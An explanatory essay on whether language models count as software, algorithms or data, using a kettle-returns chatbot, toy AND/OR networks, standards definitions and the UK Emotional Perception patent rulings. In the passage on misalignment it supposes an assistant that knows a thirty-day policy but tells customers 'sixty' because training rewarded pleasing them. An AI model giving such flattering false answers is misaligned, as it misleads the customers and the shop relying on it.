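# Are Language Models Software, and Is Their Unintended Behaviour a Bug?

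## What is a language model made of, and what do "software", "bug" and "failure" ordinarily mean?

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly estimating which fragment of text is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Programmers wrote the code that runs these models, but the content of the output depends mostly on billions of numbers that an automatic training process set. People who study, sell and regulate these systems disagree on whether those numbers count as software and on what to call unwanted output.

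Suppose a customer asks the chat assistant on a shop's website how long she has to return a kettle. The assistant outputs "You have sixty days," but the shop allows thirty. The shop's web developer would probably file this as a bug. A machine-learning engineer would more likely call it a hallucination, the common name for a fluent false statement from a language model. The manager would call it a failure, and an AI safety researcher might ask whether it was misalignment. A statistician could object to all four labels because nothing went wrong inside the model, which produces likely text, and "sixty days" is likely text in a sentence about returns.

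The words "bug" and "hallucination" imply different expectations. Someone who calls a false answer a bug expects that the flaw can be found and corrected, while someone who calls it a hallucination may expect only that such answers will occur now and then. To judge which expectation is right, we need to know what a language model is made of.

### The parts of a deployed model

"The model", in everyday talk, covers at least six things with different origins.

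| Part | What it is | Who or what produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The program that adjusts the weights | Programmers at the developer |
| Training data | Text, and often images or sound | Mostly people who had no such use in mind; the developer's staff selected and filtered it, and paid writers or other models added some |
| Weights | The numbers in the network, also called learned parameters | The training code, which computed them from the training data |
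| Inference code | The program that reads the weights and an input and computes the output | Programmers |
| System prompt | Standing instructions in plain language that come before the customer's message | Whoever deploys the model, here the shop or its supplier |
| Surrounding product | The web page, accounts, document search, filters and logs | Ordinary software engineers |

The sixty days could have come from almost any row. Perhaps the system prompt contains last year's returns policy, the document search fetched a page about mattresses, or the inference code cut off the end of a long prompt. Or everything the shop supplied may have been right, and the weights make "sixty" more likely because many shops in the training data allow sixty days. People shaped the weights through decisions such as how to design the network, what data to use and when to stop training, but nobody chose the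 value of any particular weight among the billions.

Software researchers make a similar distinction for machine-learning systems in general. *Bug Characterization in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2023) describes an online transcription service in which one component uses machine learning to turn speech into text, while others handle accounts, payments and storage. Developers write the logic of the ordinary components themselves, but for the machine-learning component they write a model and train it, and the training derives a function from the data. A flaw in one part of a system can affect another part. One issue the paper cites was in a server channel, outside the learned component, but still broke that component's interactive learning.

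They also found that nearly half of the real issues in a sample of 386 issue reports from 40 open-source systems affected machine-learning components. The study concentrated on the program level, meaning the code that people write to build and train a model, so this figure is not a count of flaws in weights.

### How the numbers produce a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the inference code uses the weights to compute a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The training code takes real text, computes the probability *p* the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower −log *p*, which raises *p*. It repeats this over a very large amount of text. When the model is in use, the inference code normally picks a token at random according to the probabilities (this is called sampling),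 appends it to the text and starts again. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as example conversations or answers that people have rated. It turns a system that continues any text into one that behaves like an assistant by changing the weights, while the inference code can stay the same.

Suppose that after "You have" the probabilities are 0.5 for "thirty", 0.3 for "fourteen" and 0.2 for "sixty". One customer in five will get the kettle answer. Most inference code has a setting called temperature, *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the probabilities become 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04 before rescaling, and "sixty" drops to about 11 percent. Near *T* = 0 the answer is always "thirty". So an engineer can nearly halve the rate of one wrong answer, or remove it, without changing the weights, though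 the same adjustment would make the error more common if "sixty" were the most likely token. This already makes it hard to say where the flaw is.

### One line of code that computes two different things

The division of labour between code and numbers is easier to see with three numbers than with billions. Here is a complete, if tiny, neural network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1:

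output 1 if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is above 0, otherwise output 0

The weights are *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* (engineers call *b* a bias). Set them to (1, 1, −1.5) and then to (1, 1, −0.5):

| *x*₁, *x*₂ | Sum with *b* = −1.5 | Output | Sum with *b* = −0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

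With the first set, the line computes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With the second, it computes OR, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. The code is identical in both cases, so someone who reads only the code can't tell which function it will compute.

Nobody has to choose the numbers by hand, either. Suppose we start from the OR weights and train on examples of AND. Whenever the output is wrong, the training rule shifts *b*, and the weight of any input that was 1, by half a unit: up if the output should have been 1, down if it should have been 0. The input (0, 0) gives 0, which is right. The input (0, 1) gives 1 where AND requires 0, so *w*₂ falls to 0.5 and *b* to −1. The weights are now (1, 0.5, −1), and the line computes AND correctly for all four inputs. A person wrote the line, the rule and the examples, but training produced the final numbers. They differ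 from the (1, 1, −1.5) a person might have picked, which also compute AND.

A language model's inference code is longer, but a bare-bones version fits in a few hundred lines, and it spends most of its time on the same multiplying and adding. The big difference is that a person can look at three numbers and see what they do, but can't do that with billions.

### Program, software, algorithm, specification

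Is (1, 1, −1.5) a very small program, or is it data that a program reads? That dispute needs room of its own, but the standard definitions are a fair place to start. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017) is a joint vocabulary from three standards bodies. (The catalogue of the Institute for Standardization of Serbia records that the draft of a new edition advanced towards its final stage in September 2025.)

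In this vocabulary, a program is a combination of instructions and data definitions that enables hardware to compute or control something. The first sense of software is broader and covers programs, procedures, and possibly the documentation and data that belong to the operation of a computer system. Weights easily fit this sense as data. A second sense covers programs, procedures, rules and documentation but omits data, and a third covers only programs. So someone who finds it obvious that a language model is software and someone who insists that weights aren't software can both cite the same dictionary entry.

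An algorithm is a finite set of well-defined rules that solves a problem in a finite number of steps. The standard's example is a full sequence of arithmetic operations for finding the sine of a number to a given precision. One algorithm can appear in many programs, each in a different language. A specification is a document that describes definitively what a system should be, so that someone can build it or check it. The same entry also gives a stricter sense, in which the description must be complete, precise and verifiable, and a description of good conversation would be hard to write to that standard.

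*On malfunctioning software* (Floridi, Fresco and Primiero, 2014) shows how these fit together by following a program for factorials from specification to execution (the factorial of 3 is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6). The specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer. The next stage sets the type of function, which here takes an integer and returns an integer. The algorithm then returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the number one below it. A programmer writes the algorithm in C, and a computer with enough memory runs it. Each stage has to satisfy the one before, so a person can make a mistake at any of them, for instance by defining the function over the wrong kind of number or by writing a sum instead of a product.

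People wrote the kettle assistant's inference code in roughly this way, but not its weights. Nobody turned "thirty days for kettles" into an algorithm and then into numbers. People who wanted a helpful assistant chose the training material and a measure of performance, and training produced whatever numbers scored well on them.

### From error to fault to failure

Engineers usually explain trouble in software as a chain from error to fault to failure. Suppose the programmer of the factorial program means to multiply but types a plus sign. This act is the error, which the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary defines, in the word's main sense, as a human action that produces an incorrect result. The plus sign in the code is the fault, for which the vocabulary lists "bug" as a synonym. When someone asks for the factorial of 3 and gets 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, that is a failure, an externally visible departure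 from the specification. The program still correctly returns 1 for the factorial of 0, so a tester who tried only that input would see no failure despite the fault. To debug is to detect, locate and correct the fault.

Sources define these words differently, and "error" varies the most. Electropedia's *error* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines it as the discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. By that definition, the error is the gap between 7 and 6, and the slip of the finger is a human error, which has its own entry, Electropedia's *human error* (2015). A University of Washington course slide uses "defect" for the bad code and "fault" for an incorrect internal state of the running program. Morovati and colleagues call the bad code an error and use "fault" for the abnormal behaviour it produces. Two papers on "faults"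 in AI systems may therefore be about different things. In the clearest usage, a human error is a person's slip, a fault or bug is a flaw in the system, and a failure is behaviour that departs from what was required.

In the kettle example, if the manager typed "sixty" into the system prompt by mistake, the typing mistake is the human error, the wrong number in the prompt is the fault, and the wrong answer to the customer is the failure. Correcting the prompt fixes the problem. If the prompt said "thirty" and the weights still led to "sixty", the answer is still clearly a failure, because the shop has a written policy, but the fault is harder to identify. ISO/IEC/IEEE define one sense of "fault" as an "incorrect step, process, or data definition" in a program, and it is far from clear that any one of several billion weights is incorrect, or that a weight set by training is a data definition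 at all. The human error is even harder to identify. Somebody did choose training data full of other shops' policies, but that may have been a sensible choice.

Some outputs are also not covered by any document. For example, the assistant might praise a rival shop's kettle, and the manager might dislike that very much without ever having written a rule against it. The same vocabulary includes a looser term, "anomaly", for a condition that deviates from expectations, which may come from a specification or merely from "someone's perceptions or experiences". By these definitions, much of what people call a bug in a chat assistant is an anomaly until somebody shows which requirement it broke.

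The term "misalignment" comes from AI safety research. It means that a model's behaviour serves a goal other than the one its developers or users intend, as distinct from the model lacking an ability. An assistant that can state the thirty-day limit correctly, but outputs "sixty" because training rewarded answers that please customers, might count as misaligned. The same error would not count if the assistant had never had access to the policy.

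### What kind of thing, and wrong by what standard?

Arguments about whether language models are software and whether their unintended behaviour is a bug tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether a model is a program, an algorithm, a body of data, or some mixture. The second is by what standard its behaviour counts as wrong. For artefacts in general, Floridi and colleagues take that standard from the specification and the design. Calling something a program or a body of data doesn't establish what that particular one is meant for, whereas calling something a screwdriver implies that it is meant for turning screws.

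We can judge whether the one-line network's output is wrong without deciding whether its numbers, (1, 1, −0.5), are a program or data. When the inputs are 0 and 1, it outputs 1. That is right if someone wanted OR, but wrong if they wanted AND, say for a machine that must start only when two people each press a button. Even if everyone agreed that the numbers were data, the machine would still start when one person pressed a button, and whoever asked for AND would still have good reason to complain.

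## Are learned weights a program, or data that a program reads?

People who say a language model is or isn't software usually want to draw a conclusion from that, for example that somebody wrote its behaviour, or that a developer could test it properly and fix whatever is wrong.

### The case against calling it software

David Manheim's *AI Is Not Software* (2024), a short essay for a general audience, begins with how people normally make software. They decide what they want a computer to do, work out how to make it do that, and write understandable instructions. If the program fails, Manheim says, the instructions entirely determine how it fails. Developers also write unit tests, which automatically check that a piece of code gives the expected result in a chosen case. When a test fails, someone edits the source code (the text programmers read and write) and rebuilds the program.

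A language model is made differently. Training "grows" it, in Manheim's word. Nobody drew up a list of features and implemented them, so Manheim holds that the model has no specification of what it should do. Developers usually test it on benchmarks meant for people, are pleased if it does reasonably well, and expect it to get some things wrong. To change it, they fine-tune it or reword the prompt rather than alter the training data and training algorithm, which Manheim regards as the nearest thing a model has to source code.

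The shop's kettle assistant fits this description well. The manager can't ask anyone to correct the returns function in the weights, because nobody wrote one. The supplier can add a sentence to the system prompt or train the model on more examples of the right answer, then ask it about kettles fifty times to see whether the change helped.

Manheim also offers two comparisons. People take, edit and store wedding photographs with software, but the photographs aren't software. If they are bad, we blame the photographer, and we can't rerun the wedding from source code to get better ones. Software also carries a video call, but the meeting isn't software. It may go badly because people came unprepared, and to get a different outcome, someone has to bring them back together and persuade them.

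The photographs show that something can be on a computer, and come from software, without being software. Manheim uses the video call to go further, asking in a reply to a commenter whether the thing that controls the body on the screen is software or data, and then asking the same about the thing that controls an AI system's output. The body on the screen is controlled by a person, who is somewhere else and will still be there if the connection drops. There is no such person behind a language model's output, which a computer can reproduce exactly given the same weights, inference code, input and random numbers. The comparison therefore assumes the point in dispute, that something other than code and numbers is responsible for what the model does.

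### What the commenters replied

Several people who replied to the essay thought that Manheim had rediscovered the difference between code and data. One of them compared the weights to a photo, which is data, and the program that uses them to a photo editor, which is software. It is therefore inaccurate, this commenter wrote, to say that the whole system isn't software. The commenter agreed that a developer can't find and patch a faulty function in the weights, but preferred to say that "these intuitions aren't true for everything software does".

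Another commenter objected to almost every step. Inference consists entirely of executing code, including the function that supplies the random numbers. Most software contains data as well as instructions. Ordinary programs also fail for reasons other than their instructions, such as corrupt data or a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. And developers can write unit tests for a model if they fix the temperature and the seed (the number that starts the sequence of pseudo-random numbers). These corrections are right, and they refute Manheim's claim that human instructions fully account for software's failures. But a unit test with a fixed seed is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows only that the assistant outputs "thirty" for one wording of the question and one run of random numbers, and customers will use thousands of wordings.

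The reply Manheim liked best came from a commenter called gjm, who wrote that an AI system is software in something like the way a human being is chemistry. Chemical processes run the body, and doctors can sometimes fix a problem with a chemical, but chemistry seldom explains why a person did something. Likewise, engineers sometimes fix a problem in an AI system by changing code, but the code seldom explains why the system behaved as it did. Manheim answered that this was part of what he had been trying to say. If so, his thesis is much milder than his title, because gjm's comparison treats AI systems as software, just as it treats people as made of chemicals.

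A third reply was that trained models are a new layer on top of software, as software was on top of hardware, and that it matters little whether the word "software" still technically applies. In the earlier case, a hardware enthusiast could correctly insist that software is only a way of setting switches, since it does nothing that hardware doesn't do, but would not have predicted that programming would become a profession.

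One engineer disputed even this, arguing that designers can use models in safety-critical machines like any other part. They already assume that every component will sometimes fail, so they install two steering motors, or write a controller that takes over when a model's confidence is low. Manheim replied that factories use similar methods to control variation in human work, and nobody concludes from this that people belong in the same category as motors or software scripts.

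When commenters pressed him, Manheim said he was asking whether calling these systems software helps people think about them. He believes it misleads them, because a listener who hears "software" will assume that somebody wrote the behaviour, checked it and can correct it. The essay's only evidence for this is Manheim's own impression. The commenter who objected to almost every step had the opposite impression, that people who think of AI as software discuss concrete, fixable problems, while others tend to drift into philosophy.

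### The case for calling the weights code

About six years before Manheim's essay, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. In ordinary programming, which his essay *Software 2.0* (2017) calls Software 1.0, a person writes each line and so picks out one program from all the possible ones. In Software 2.0, a person states a goal, such as matching a set of examples, and chooses the design of a network. A computer then searches for weights that meet the goal. Karpathy accepted that no human writes the weights, but he still called them code. He compared the data and the network design to source code, training to compiling, and the trained network to the compiled program. On this account, people who collect and clean data do much of the work that programmers used to do.

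Karpathy called weights software, but he also warned that networks can fail in embarrassing ways and can silently pick up biases from their data. He did not infer that networks are easy to understand or repair, which is what Manheim fears the word will suggest. Karpathy and Manheim nearly agree about where the source code is, since both say it is what goes into training.

The comparison with compiling is imperfect because training examples specify behaviour less completely than source code does. A compiler translates source code into instructions for a processor, and the definition of the programming language fixes what those instructions must do for almost any input. In the one-line network, the hand-picked weights (1, 1, −1.5) and the trained weights (1, 0.5, −1) both give the correct output for all four examples of AND. Suppose someone replaces the machine's two buttons with sensors that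 measure how firmly each person presses, and the readings are 0.8 and 0.5. The hand-picked weights give 0.8 + 0.5 − 1.5 = −0.2, so the output is 0 and the machine stays off. The trained weights give 0.8 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.05, so the output is 1 and the machine starts. The examples don't show either output to be wrong.

In a 2025 talk, Karpathy added Software 3.0, in which the program is a prompt in ordinary English and the language model is a new kind of computer that runs it. The weights, which were the program in Software 2.0, are now part of the computer. Both descriptions can be reasonable, because people tend to call the part they change "the program" when they keep the rest fixed. An engineer who loads different weights into the same inference code will think of the weights as the program, while the shop's web developer, who never touches the weights, will think of the system prompt as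 the program.

### Why computing has no sharp line between code and data

An ordinary computer stores instructions and data in the same memory, both as numbers. In a text file, the number 65 stands for the letter A. On Intel's 8086 processor, released in 1978, the same number is an instruction to add one to the CX register. Someone who sees only the number can't tell which it is. It works as an instruction if the processor executes it.

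In 1936, before any such machine had been built, the mathematician Alan Turing described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other computing machine and does what that machine would do. The description is data for the universal machine, but it is the program for a person who wants the other machine's results. An interpreter, such as Python's, works on the same principle. It takes a text file as input and carries out what the text specifies, and people still call the file a program. A compiler also takes a program as input, and produces another program.

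We can move the weights across the line ourselves. Write the hand-picked AND weights into the one-line network and simplify, and it becomes:

output 1 if *x*₁ + *x*₂ is above 1.5, otherwise output 0

Now there is only a short program with a constant in it, and no separate weights. One of Manheim's commenters pointed out that a developer could do the same with a large network, by building the weights into the program as constants. The program would be extremely long, but it would compute the same probabilities, so the kettle assistant would output "sixty" just as often. Whether weights count as data therefore depends partly on whether someone stores them in a separate file.

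Another commenter gave a good reason not to call every file a program, even if the line between programs and data is this easy to cross. The numbers in a photo file also determine what a viewer shows, but code is the kind of data that can be run on other data. Weights are like that because they help turn a customer's new question into a reply. A photo takes no further input, so the viewer shows the same picture every time.

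But tables of numbers that few people would call programs also pass this test. A payroll program uses a table of tax rates to calculate the tax on each salary. If someone changes a rate from 20 to 25 percent, the same code computes a different tax. Credit scoring is closer to machine learning, because a statistical procedure can set the numbers a bank's computer uses to score an application. A commenter noted that such scores go back to the 1950s. These cases seem to differ from a language model in degree. Somebody wrote the steps of the payroll calculation, and the table supplies a few amounts, whereas a language model's weights account for nearly everything that makes its output useful. With random weights, the same inference code produces gibberish.

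In another respect, weights are more limited than a Python program. A Python program can determine which operations the computer performs and how many, but in a typical network the inference code performs the same number of multiplications and additions for each token whatever the weights are, which Karpathy listed as an advantage. The weights change the results of those operations, which affects which token comes next and when the reply ends. Researchers have to look inside networks to find out whether training builds recognisable procedures out of these fixed steps.

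### Four supposed marks of software

Manheim describes software as having at least four features that might distinguish it from weights: a person wrote it, a person can read it, it consists of instructions, and someone can change one part without breaking the rest. Other familiar things on computers lack some of these features.

| | Did a person write it? | Can a person read it? | Does it consist of instructions? | Can someone change one part safely? |
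|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Compiled machine code | No | With great effort | Yes | Seldom |
| Stored table of sines | Usually not | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evolved program | No | Often not | Yes | Often not |
| Weather model | Mostly | Yes, piece by piece | Yes | Often not |
| Weights of a language model | No | No | Disputed | Seldom |

A program doesn't need a human author. Compilers produce the machine code that processors run, and few programmers ever look at it. A person might still count as the author of that code, since the compiler only translates what they wrote, but evolved programs don't have an author even in this sense. In genetic programming, a computer generates many small programs at random, scores them on a task, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to produce the next batch. After enough rounds, it may find a program that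 does the task well. No person wrote that program or any source code for it, but it is an ordinary list of instructions, and people readily call it a program. Training a language model is a lot like this process.

Readability also fails as a test of whether something is a program. A company that has lost the source code of its payroll system and has only the compiled version still runs payroll software, although the software is hard to maintain, especially if tax law changes.

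Learned weights can be data and still be part of a program, at least under the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition, in which a program combines instructions with data definitions. This weakens the most promising of the four grounds for excluding weights from software, which is that software must consist of instructions and weights don't look like instructions. A program that needs the sine of an angle, for example, can calculate it step by step or look it up in a stored table, which is often faster. A programmer who replaces the calculation with the table changes how the program works, but the table is still part of the program.

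Weather programs can be hard to change safely, even though people wrote their equations for moving air and water. The programs also contain constants for things too small to calculate directly, such as the droplets in a cloud, and scientists tune some of these constants until the results match observations. If a forecast has too much rain over the mountains, a scientist can adjust a constant, but this may also alter temperatures far away. Nobody can tell what tomorrow's forecast will be without running the program. Language models seem similar in these ways, but weather scientists have the large advantage of being able to check a forecast against the next day's weather.

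None of the four features separates weights from everything that people call software. Weights are still unusual because they lack authorship, readability and safe editing all at once, and whether they contain instructions is disputed. Manheim compared language models with well-kept, handwritten source code, the kind of software most people imagine, and the two do differ. That difference supports a warning about what to expect from a model better than it supports the claim that AI isn't software.

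### Three courts and a music recommender

British courts had to decide a version of this question between 2023 and 2026. Emotional Perception AI had applied for a patent on a system that recommends music. The UK's Patents Act 1977 doesn't allow patents for "a program for a computer" as such, a rule that corresponds to Article 52 of the European Patent Convention, so the company wanted to show that its neural network was not a program. The Comptroller-General of Patents, who heads the Intellectual Property Office, argued that it was.

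The system's training uses pairs of tracks, each with a written description of how people hear it, such as "sad and relaxing". One network turns the two descriptions into points in a space, where a large distance means that people hear the tracks very differently. A second network places the same tracks in another space according to measurable properties like tone, timbre and speed. Training adjusts the second network so that its distance comes closer to the first network's. If the descriptions are 2 units apart and the second network puts the tracks 5 apart, training moves the tracks closer together. After many pairs, the operator freezes the weights. The second network can then place a track that nobody has described, even though no one wrote a rule connecting timbre with sadness. The system recommends a track whose point lies nearby.

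In June 2022 Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the Intellectual Property Office, refused the application. He reasoned that the network was no more than a computer program, because a programmer defines the problem and the training method, and the network builds its model within those limits.

In the High Court, Sir Anthony Mann reversed the decision in *Emotional Perception AI Ltd v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023). After the hearing he asked both sides what the computer was and where the program was, because neither had clearly said. The Comptroller's counsel conceded that a network in the form of physical electronics, with real components for neurons and wires for links, has no program to which the exclusion applies. The judge didn't decide whether the concession was correct, but he reasoned from it that a network emulated on an ordinary computer isn't running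 a program either, because its virtual neurons and links work in the same way as the physical ones. He saw the emulation as operating at a different level from the code underneath it, and following what it had learned for itself instead of code that a human had given it. The only program he found was the one that carried out the training.

His step from electronics to emulation is sound. It is hard to see why the same network, with the same weights and outputs, should be a program when it is emulated but not when it is built in electronics. But someone who thinks the emulated network is a program can equally use this argument to conclude that the physical one is too.

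In the Court of Appeal case *Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks v Emotional Perception AI Limited* (2024), Lord Justice Birss defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. The company argued for a narrower definition, in which a program is a series of "if-then" statements written by a human programmer. It said that nobody could have programmed its neural network, because nobody understood the solution to the problem before training found it.

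Birss rejected each restriction. Compilers produce machine code, so he saw no reason for the law to treat instructions from a computer differently from instructions from a person. He considered it irrelevant how difficult the problem was or that training had produced the weights. Freezing the weights made no difference, since the chip in a payment card or a washing machine may hold a program that nobody can change. The instructions also did not have to form a logical series. He concluded that the weights and biases themselves were the program, because a different set would make the same machine process information differently. In the same way, different numbers made the one-line network compute AND or OR.

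This is too broad as a general definition, because new tax rates also make a payroll machine process information differently. The company appealed again, and in February 2026 the five UK Supreme Court judges in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026) unanimously defined a program as a set of instructions that a computer of any kind can follow to produce desired manipulations of data. CMS's *Emotional perception reaches the top*, a commentary from a law firm that acted for two professional bodies in the case, reports that the judges found the Court of Appeal's definitions too broad. A network is an abstract model that applies a series of mathematical operations to numbers and outputs numbers, and engineers can implement it on many kinds of hardware. The judges treated the hardware as the computer and the network as a whole as the program.

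The Supreme Court's "as a whole" improves on the Court of Appeal's answer, because the list (1, 1, −1.5) computes AND only together with the network's formula. If the formula output 1 when the sum was below 0 instead of above it, the same three numbers would give 0 only when both inputs were 1, which is the opposite of AND. In the Supreme Court's account, the program includes the weights, the arrangement of the neurons, the links between them and the function each neuron applies. On this account, the kettle assistant's program consists of the weights and the part of the inference code that lays out the network.

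The judges also addressed the two points that the company, like Manheim, had relied on most. The first was that no person wrote the instructions. According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artifical Neural Networks are "programs for computers* (2026), an online report of the judgment, the law draws no distinction between instructions from a computer and instructions from a human being. The same applies to a network whose frozen weights a manufacturer has built into identical circuits. The second point was that nobody can foresee the output. According to the passage that CMS quote, a computer's manipulations of data are predictable in the sense that the instructions determine them, even though people may be unable to foresee the results. Weather forecasting and most arithmetic on large numbers are examples.

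### A program, but not a program "as such"

The company won its appeal even though the Supreme Court rejected its argument about programs. For twenty years, judges in England and Wales had asked what an invention added to existing knowledge, and whether that contribution was technical. The court replaced this test with the European Patent Office's approach, under which the exclusion for programs doesn't apply to a claim that involves any physical hardware, however ordinary. The judges called this hurdle very low. A claim to the abstract neural network alone would have been a claim to a program as such, but the company met the test because it claimed a system that had to run on a machine and also included a database, a communications network and a user's device.

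They then sent the case back for what they called an intermediate step, in which an examiner sets aside any feature that doesn't contribute to the invention's technical character before asking whether the rest is new and inventive. On 1 October 2026 a hearing officer refused the application again. Uzbeck and Bell (2026) explain in *Emotional Perception* that he accepted that the claim was not to a program as such. But he held that a better recommendation, meaning a track that feels closer to what the listener wanted, is not a technical result. The system didn't find the track faster or with less computing power. Once he set aside the details of training, only hardware running a program that selects and outputs a file remained, and he considered that obvious. If the better recommendation had counted as technical, he would have found the application inventive. The company had until 29 October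 to appeal, and a commentator in *AI Patents Post-Emotional Perception* (2026), published by the patent attorneys Marks & Clerk, expected it to do so.

### How far a patent ruling reaches

Some of the Supreme Court's reasons apply only to patent law. The judges were interpreting a phrase in a 1973 treaty and didn't want to tie it to whatever kind of computer is common today. They also thought that British courts should normally follow the European Patent Office's highest board. But the comparison with compiled code is a good argument outside patent law too, and so is the point that the same network can run on many kinds of hardware. Both count against the claim that weights can't belong to a program because no person wrote them.

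The ruling concerned a music recommender, but a language model is also a network of weighted connections that turns numbers into numbers, so a British court would probably classify it the same way for the same purpose. Even within patent law, though, other labels fit as well as "program". The Court of Appeal cited a European board which held that a neural network relates to both computer programs and mathematical methods.

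The label "program" also did little to determine whether the company won. The company lost in 2024 after the judges decided that the weights were a program, won in 2026 after the judges decided that the network was a program, and lost again later that year because of the nature of musical taste.

None of the judges had to consider Manheim's concern. Birss called it irrelevant how a program came into being, which was reasonable for deciding whether a statute covers it. But how the weights came into being may be the most important fact available to an engineer who wants to know why the kettle assistant outputs "sixty days". The Supreme Court's definition mentions *desired* manipulations of data, but the judges had no reason to say whose desires count, or what to call output that nobody desired. Product liability law needs its own test for whether a product is defective.

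## Is a language model an algorithm, or does it contain algorithms?

The UK Supreme Court could call the music recommender's network a program without knowing what algorithm, or method, the network uses to place one sad track near another. People who call a language model an algorithm may mean that its training procedure is an algorithm, that the computation it performs with fixed weights is one, or that training has left a further algorithm in the weights, which no person wrote. A definition is enough to settle the first two claims. Testing the third requires experiments, and researchers disagree about what results would establish it.

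### Training and running a model

The computer scientist Donald Knuth gave a fuller definition of an algorithm than the ISO/IEC/IEEE vocabulary does, in his textbook *The Art of Computer Programming*, which first appeared in 1968. He listed five features:

- Finiteness: the procedure always stops after a finite number of steps.
- Definiteness: each step leaves no doubt about what to do.
- Input: the procedure takes some inputs, or possibly none.
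- Output: it gives at least one output.
- Effectiveness: its operations are basic enough that a person could carry them out exactly with pencil and paper.

A recipe that tells the cook to add salt to taste fails on definiteness.

Training meets these tests fairly well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes learning algorithms as methods that calculate the right weights for a task, and names backpropagation as the most widely used method for learning from examples with known answers. The half-unit rule that turned the OR network into an AND network is a much simpler case. It takes the starting weights and the examples as inputs, produces new weights as output, and only adds or subtracts at each step.

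Finiteness is less certain. The half-unit rule stopped because it reached weights that gave the right output for all four examples. If the examples had required the machine to start when exactly one person presses a button, no choice of *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* would have given the right output in all four cases, and the rule would have gone on adjusting the weights for ever. To count as an algorithm, it needs an extra instruction, such as "stop after a thousand rounds". Developers can set a similar limit when training a language model. But if an engineer watches the results and stops when they look good enough, the instruction to stop isn't definite, because it depends on the engineer's judgement.

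Nearly all current language models use a network design called the transformer. The technical report *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) provides pseudocode for it, meaning a program-like description for human readers, because apparently nobody had published any. The report puts the essentially complete pseudocode at about 50 lines, compared with thousands of lines of real source code. This gap illustrates the difference between an algorithm and a program. Real source code also has to deal with memory, files and particular chips, which don't affect the method.

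With fixed weights, one run of the network takes the text so far and returns a list of token probabilities. The number of steps is fixed in advance for a text of a given length, and a person could in principle do each step by hand. A model with ten billion weights needs roughly twenty billion multiplications and additions for each token, so a person doing one per second without stopping would take about 630 years to finish the first token.

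Definiteness is harder to establish because computers round numbers, which means the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 after each addition, so the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Chips that divide a long sum among many processors may not always add in the same order, so the same model can give slightly different probabilities for the same text. A mathematical description that leaves out rounding and order is still definite, but the hardware only approximates it.

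Whether two models run the same algorithm also depends on whether we count the weights as an input or as part of the procedure. If the weights are an input, every model with the same design runs the same algorithm, and so do the AND and OR versions of the one-line network. If they are part of the procedure, each trained model is its own algorithm. We can describe a model either way, just as we can treat its weights as data or as part of a program.

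### Does random sampling matter?

Sampling happens after a single run of the network, so the run itself contains no step like "pick a token at random", which might seem to break the rule that every step must be definite because it doesn't settle which token to pick. In the kettle example, the run outputs a list of probabilities, 0.5 for "thirty", 0.3 for "fourteen" and 0.2 for "sixty", and the list is the same each time apart from rounding.

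Randomness comes in afterwards, and we can treat it as one more input. Suppose the inference code receives a number between 0 and 1 and picks "thirty" if the number is below 0.5, "fourteen" if it is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and "sixty" otherwise. Given 0.91, the code has to pick "sixty". Once the code has the number, every step is definite, whether the number came from a formula or from a physical source of noise. Computer scientists also count procedures that make random choices as algorithms, and call them randomised algorithms.

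The model runs once for each token in a reply, and the loop ends when it outputs a special end marker. It might never output that marker, so the loop is guaranteed to end only if the inference code sets a maximum length, which it normally does.

A language model is therefore an algorithm in Knuth's sense, with minor qualifications about rounding and a length limit. But the same 50 lines of pseudocode with random weights would also pass Knuth's five tests, even though the output would be gibberish. Passing the tests doesn't explain how a trained model gets from a question about kettles to the word "thirty".

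In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026) argue that rewarding a model for predicting the next token during training doesn't imply that predicting tokens is all the model does. They call this mistaken inference the redescription fallacy. Fine-tuning, they point out, trains models for other things as well, and a training objective doesn't completely describe the resulting system. For example, a network might predict the next token in a sum by remembering similar sums or by adding, and the training objective is the same in both cases.

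### Three accounts of a learned algorithm

In *Algorithms for Neural Networks* (2024), the philosopher John Morrison compares three accounts of what it would mean for a network to add, rather than merely give the right answers. His example is a network that learns to turn 1 into 4, 2 into 6, 3 into 8 and 4 into 10. It could do so by doubling the input and then adding two, or by adding one and then doubling.

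| Input *x* | Double it | Then add 2 | Add 1 | Then double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The two methods give the same answer for every number, because 2*x* + 2 equals 2(*x* + 1). They differ only in their intermediate results.

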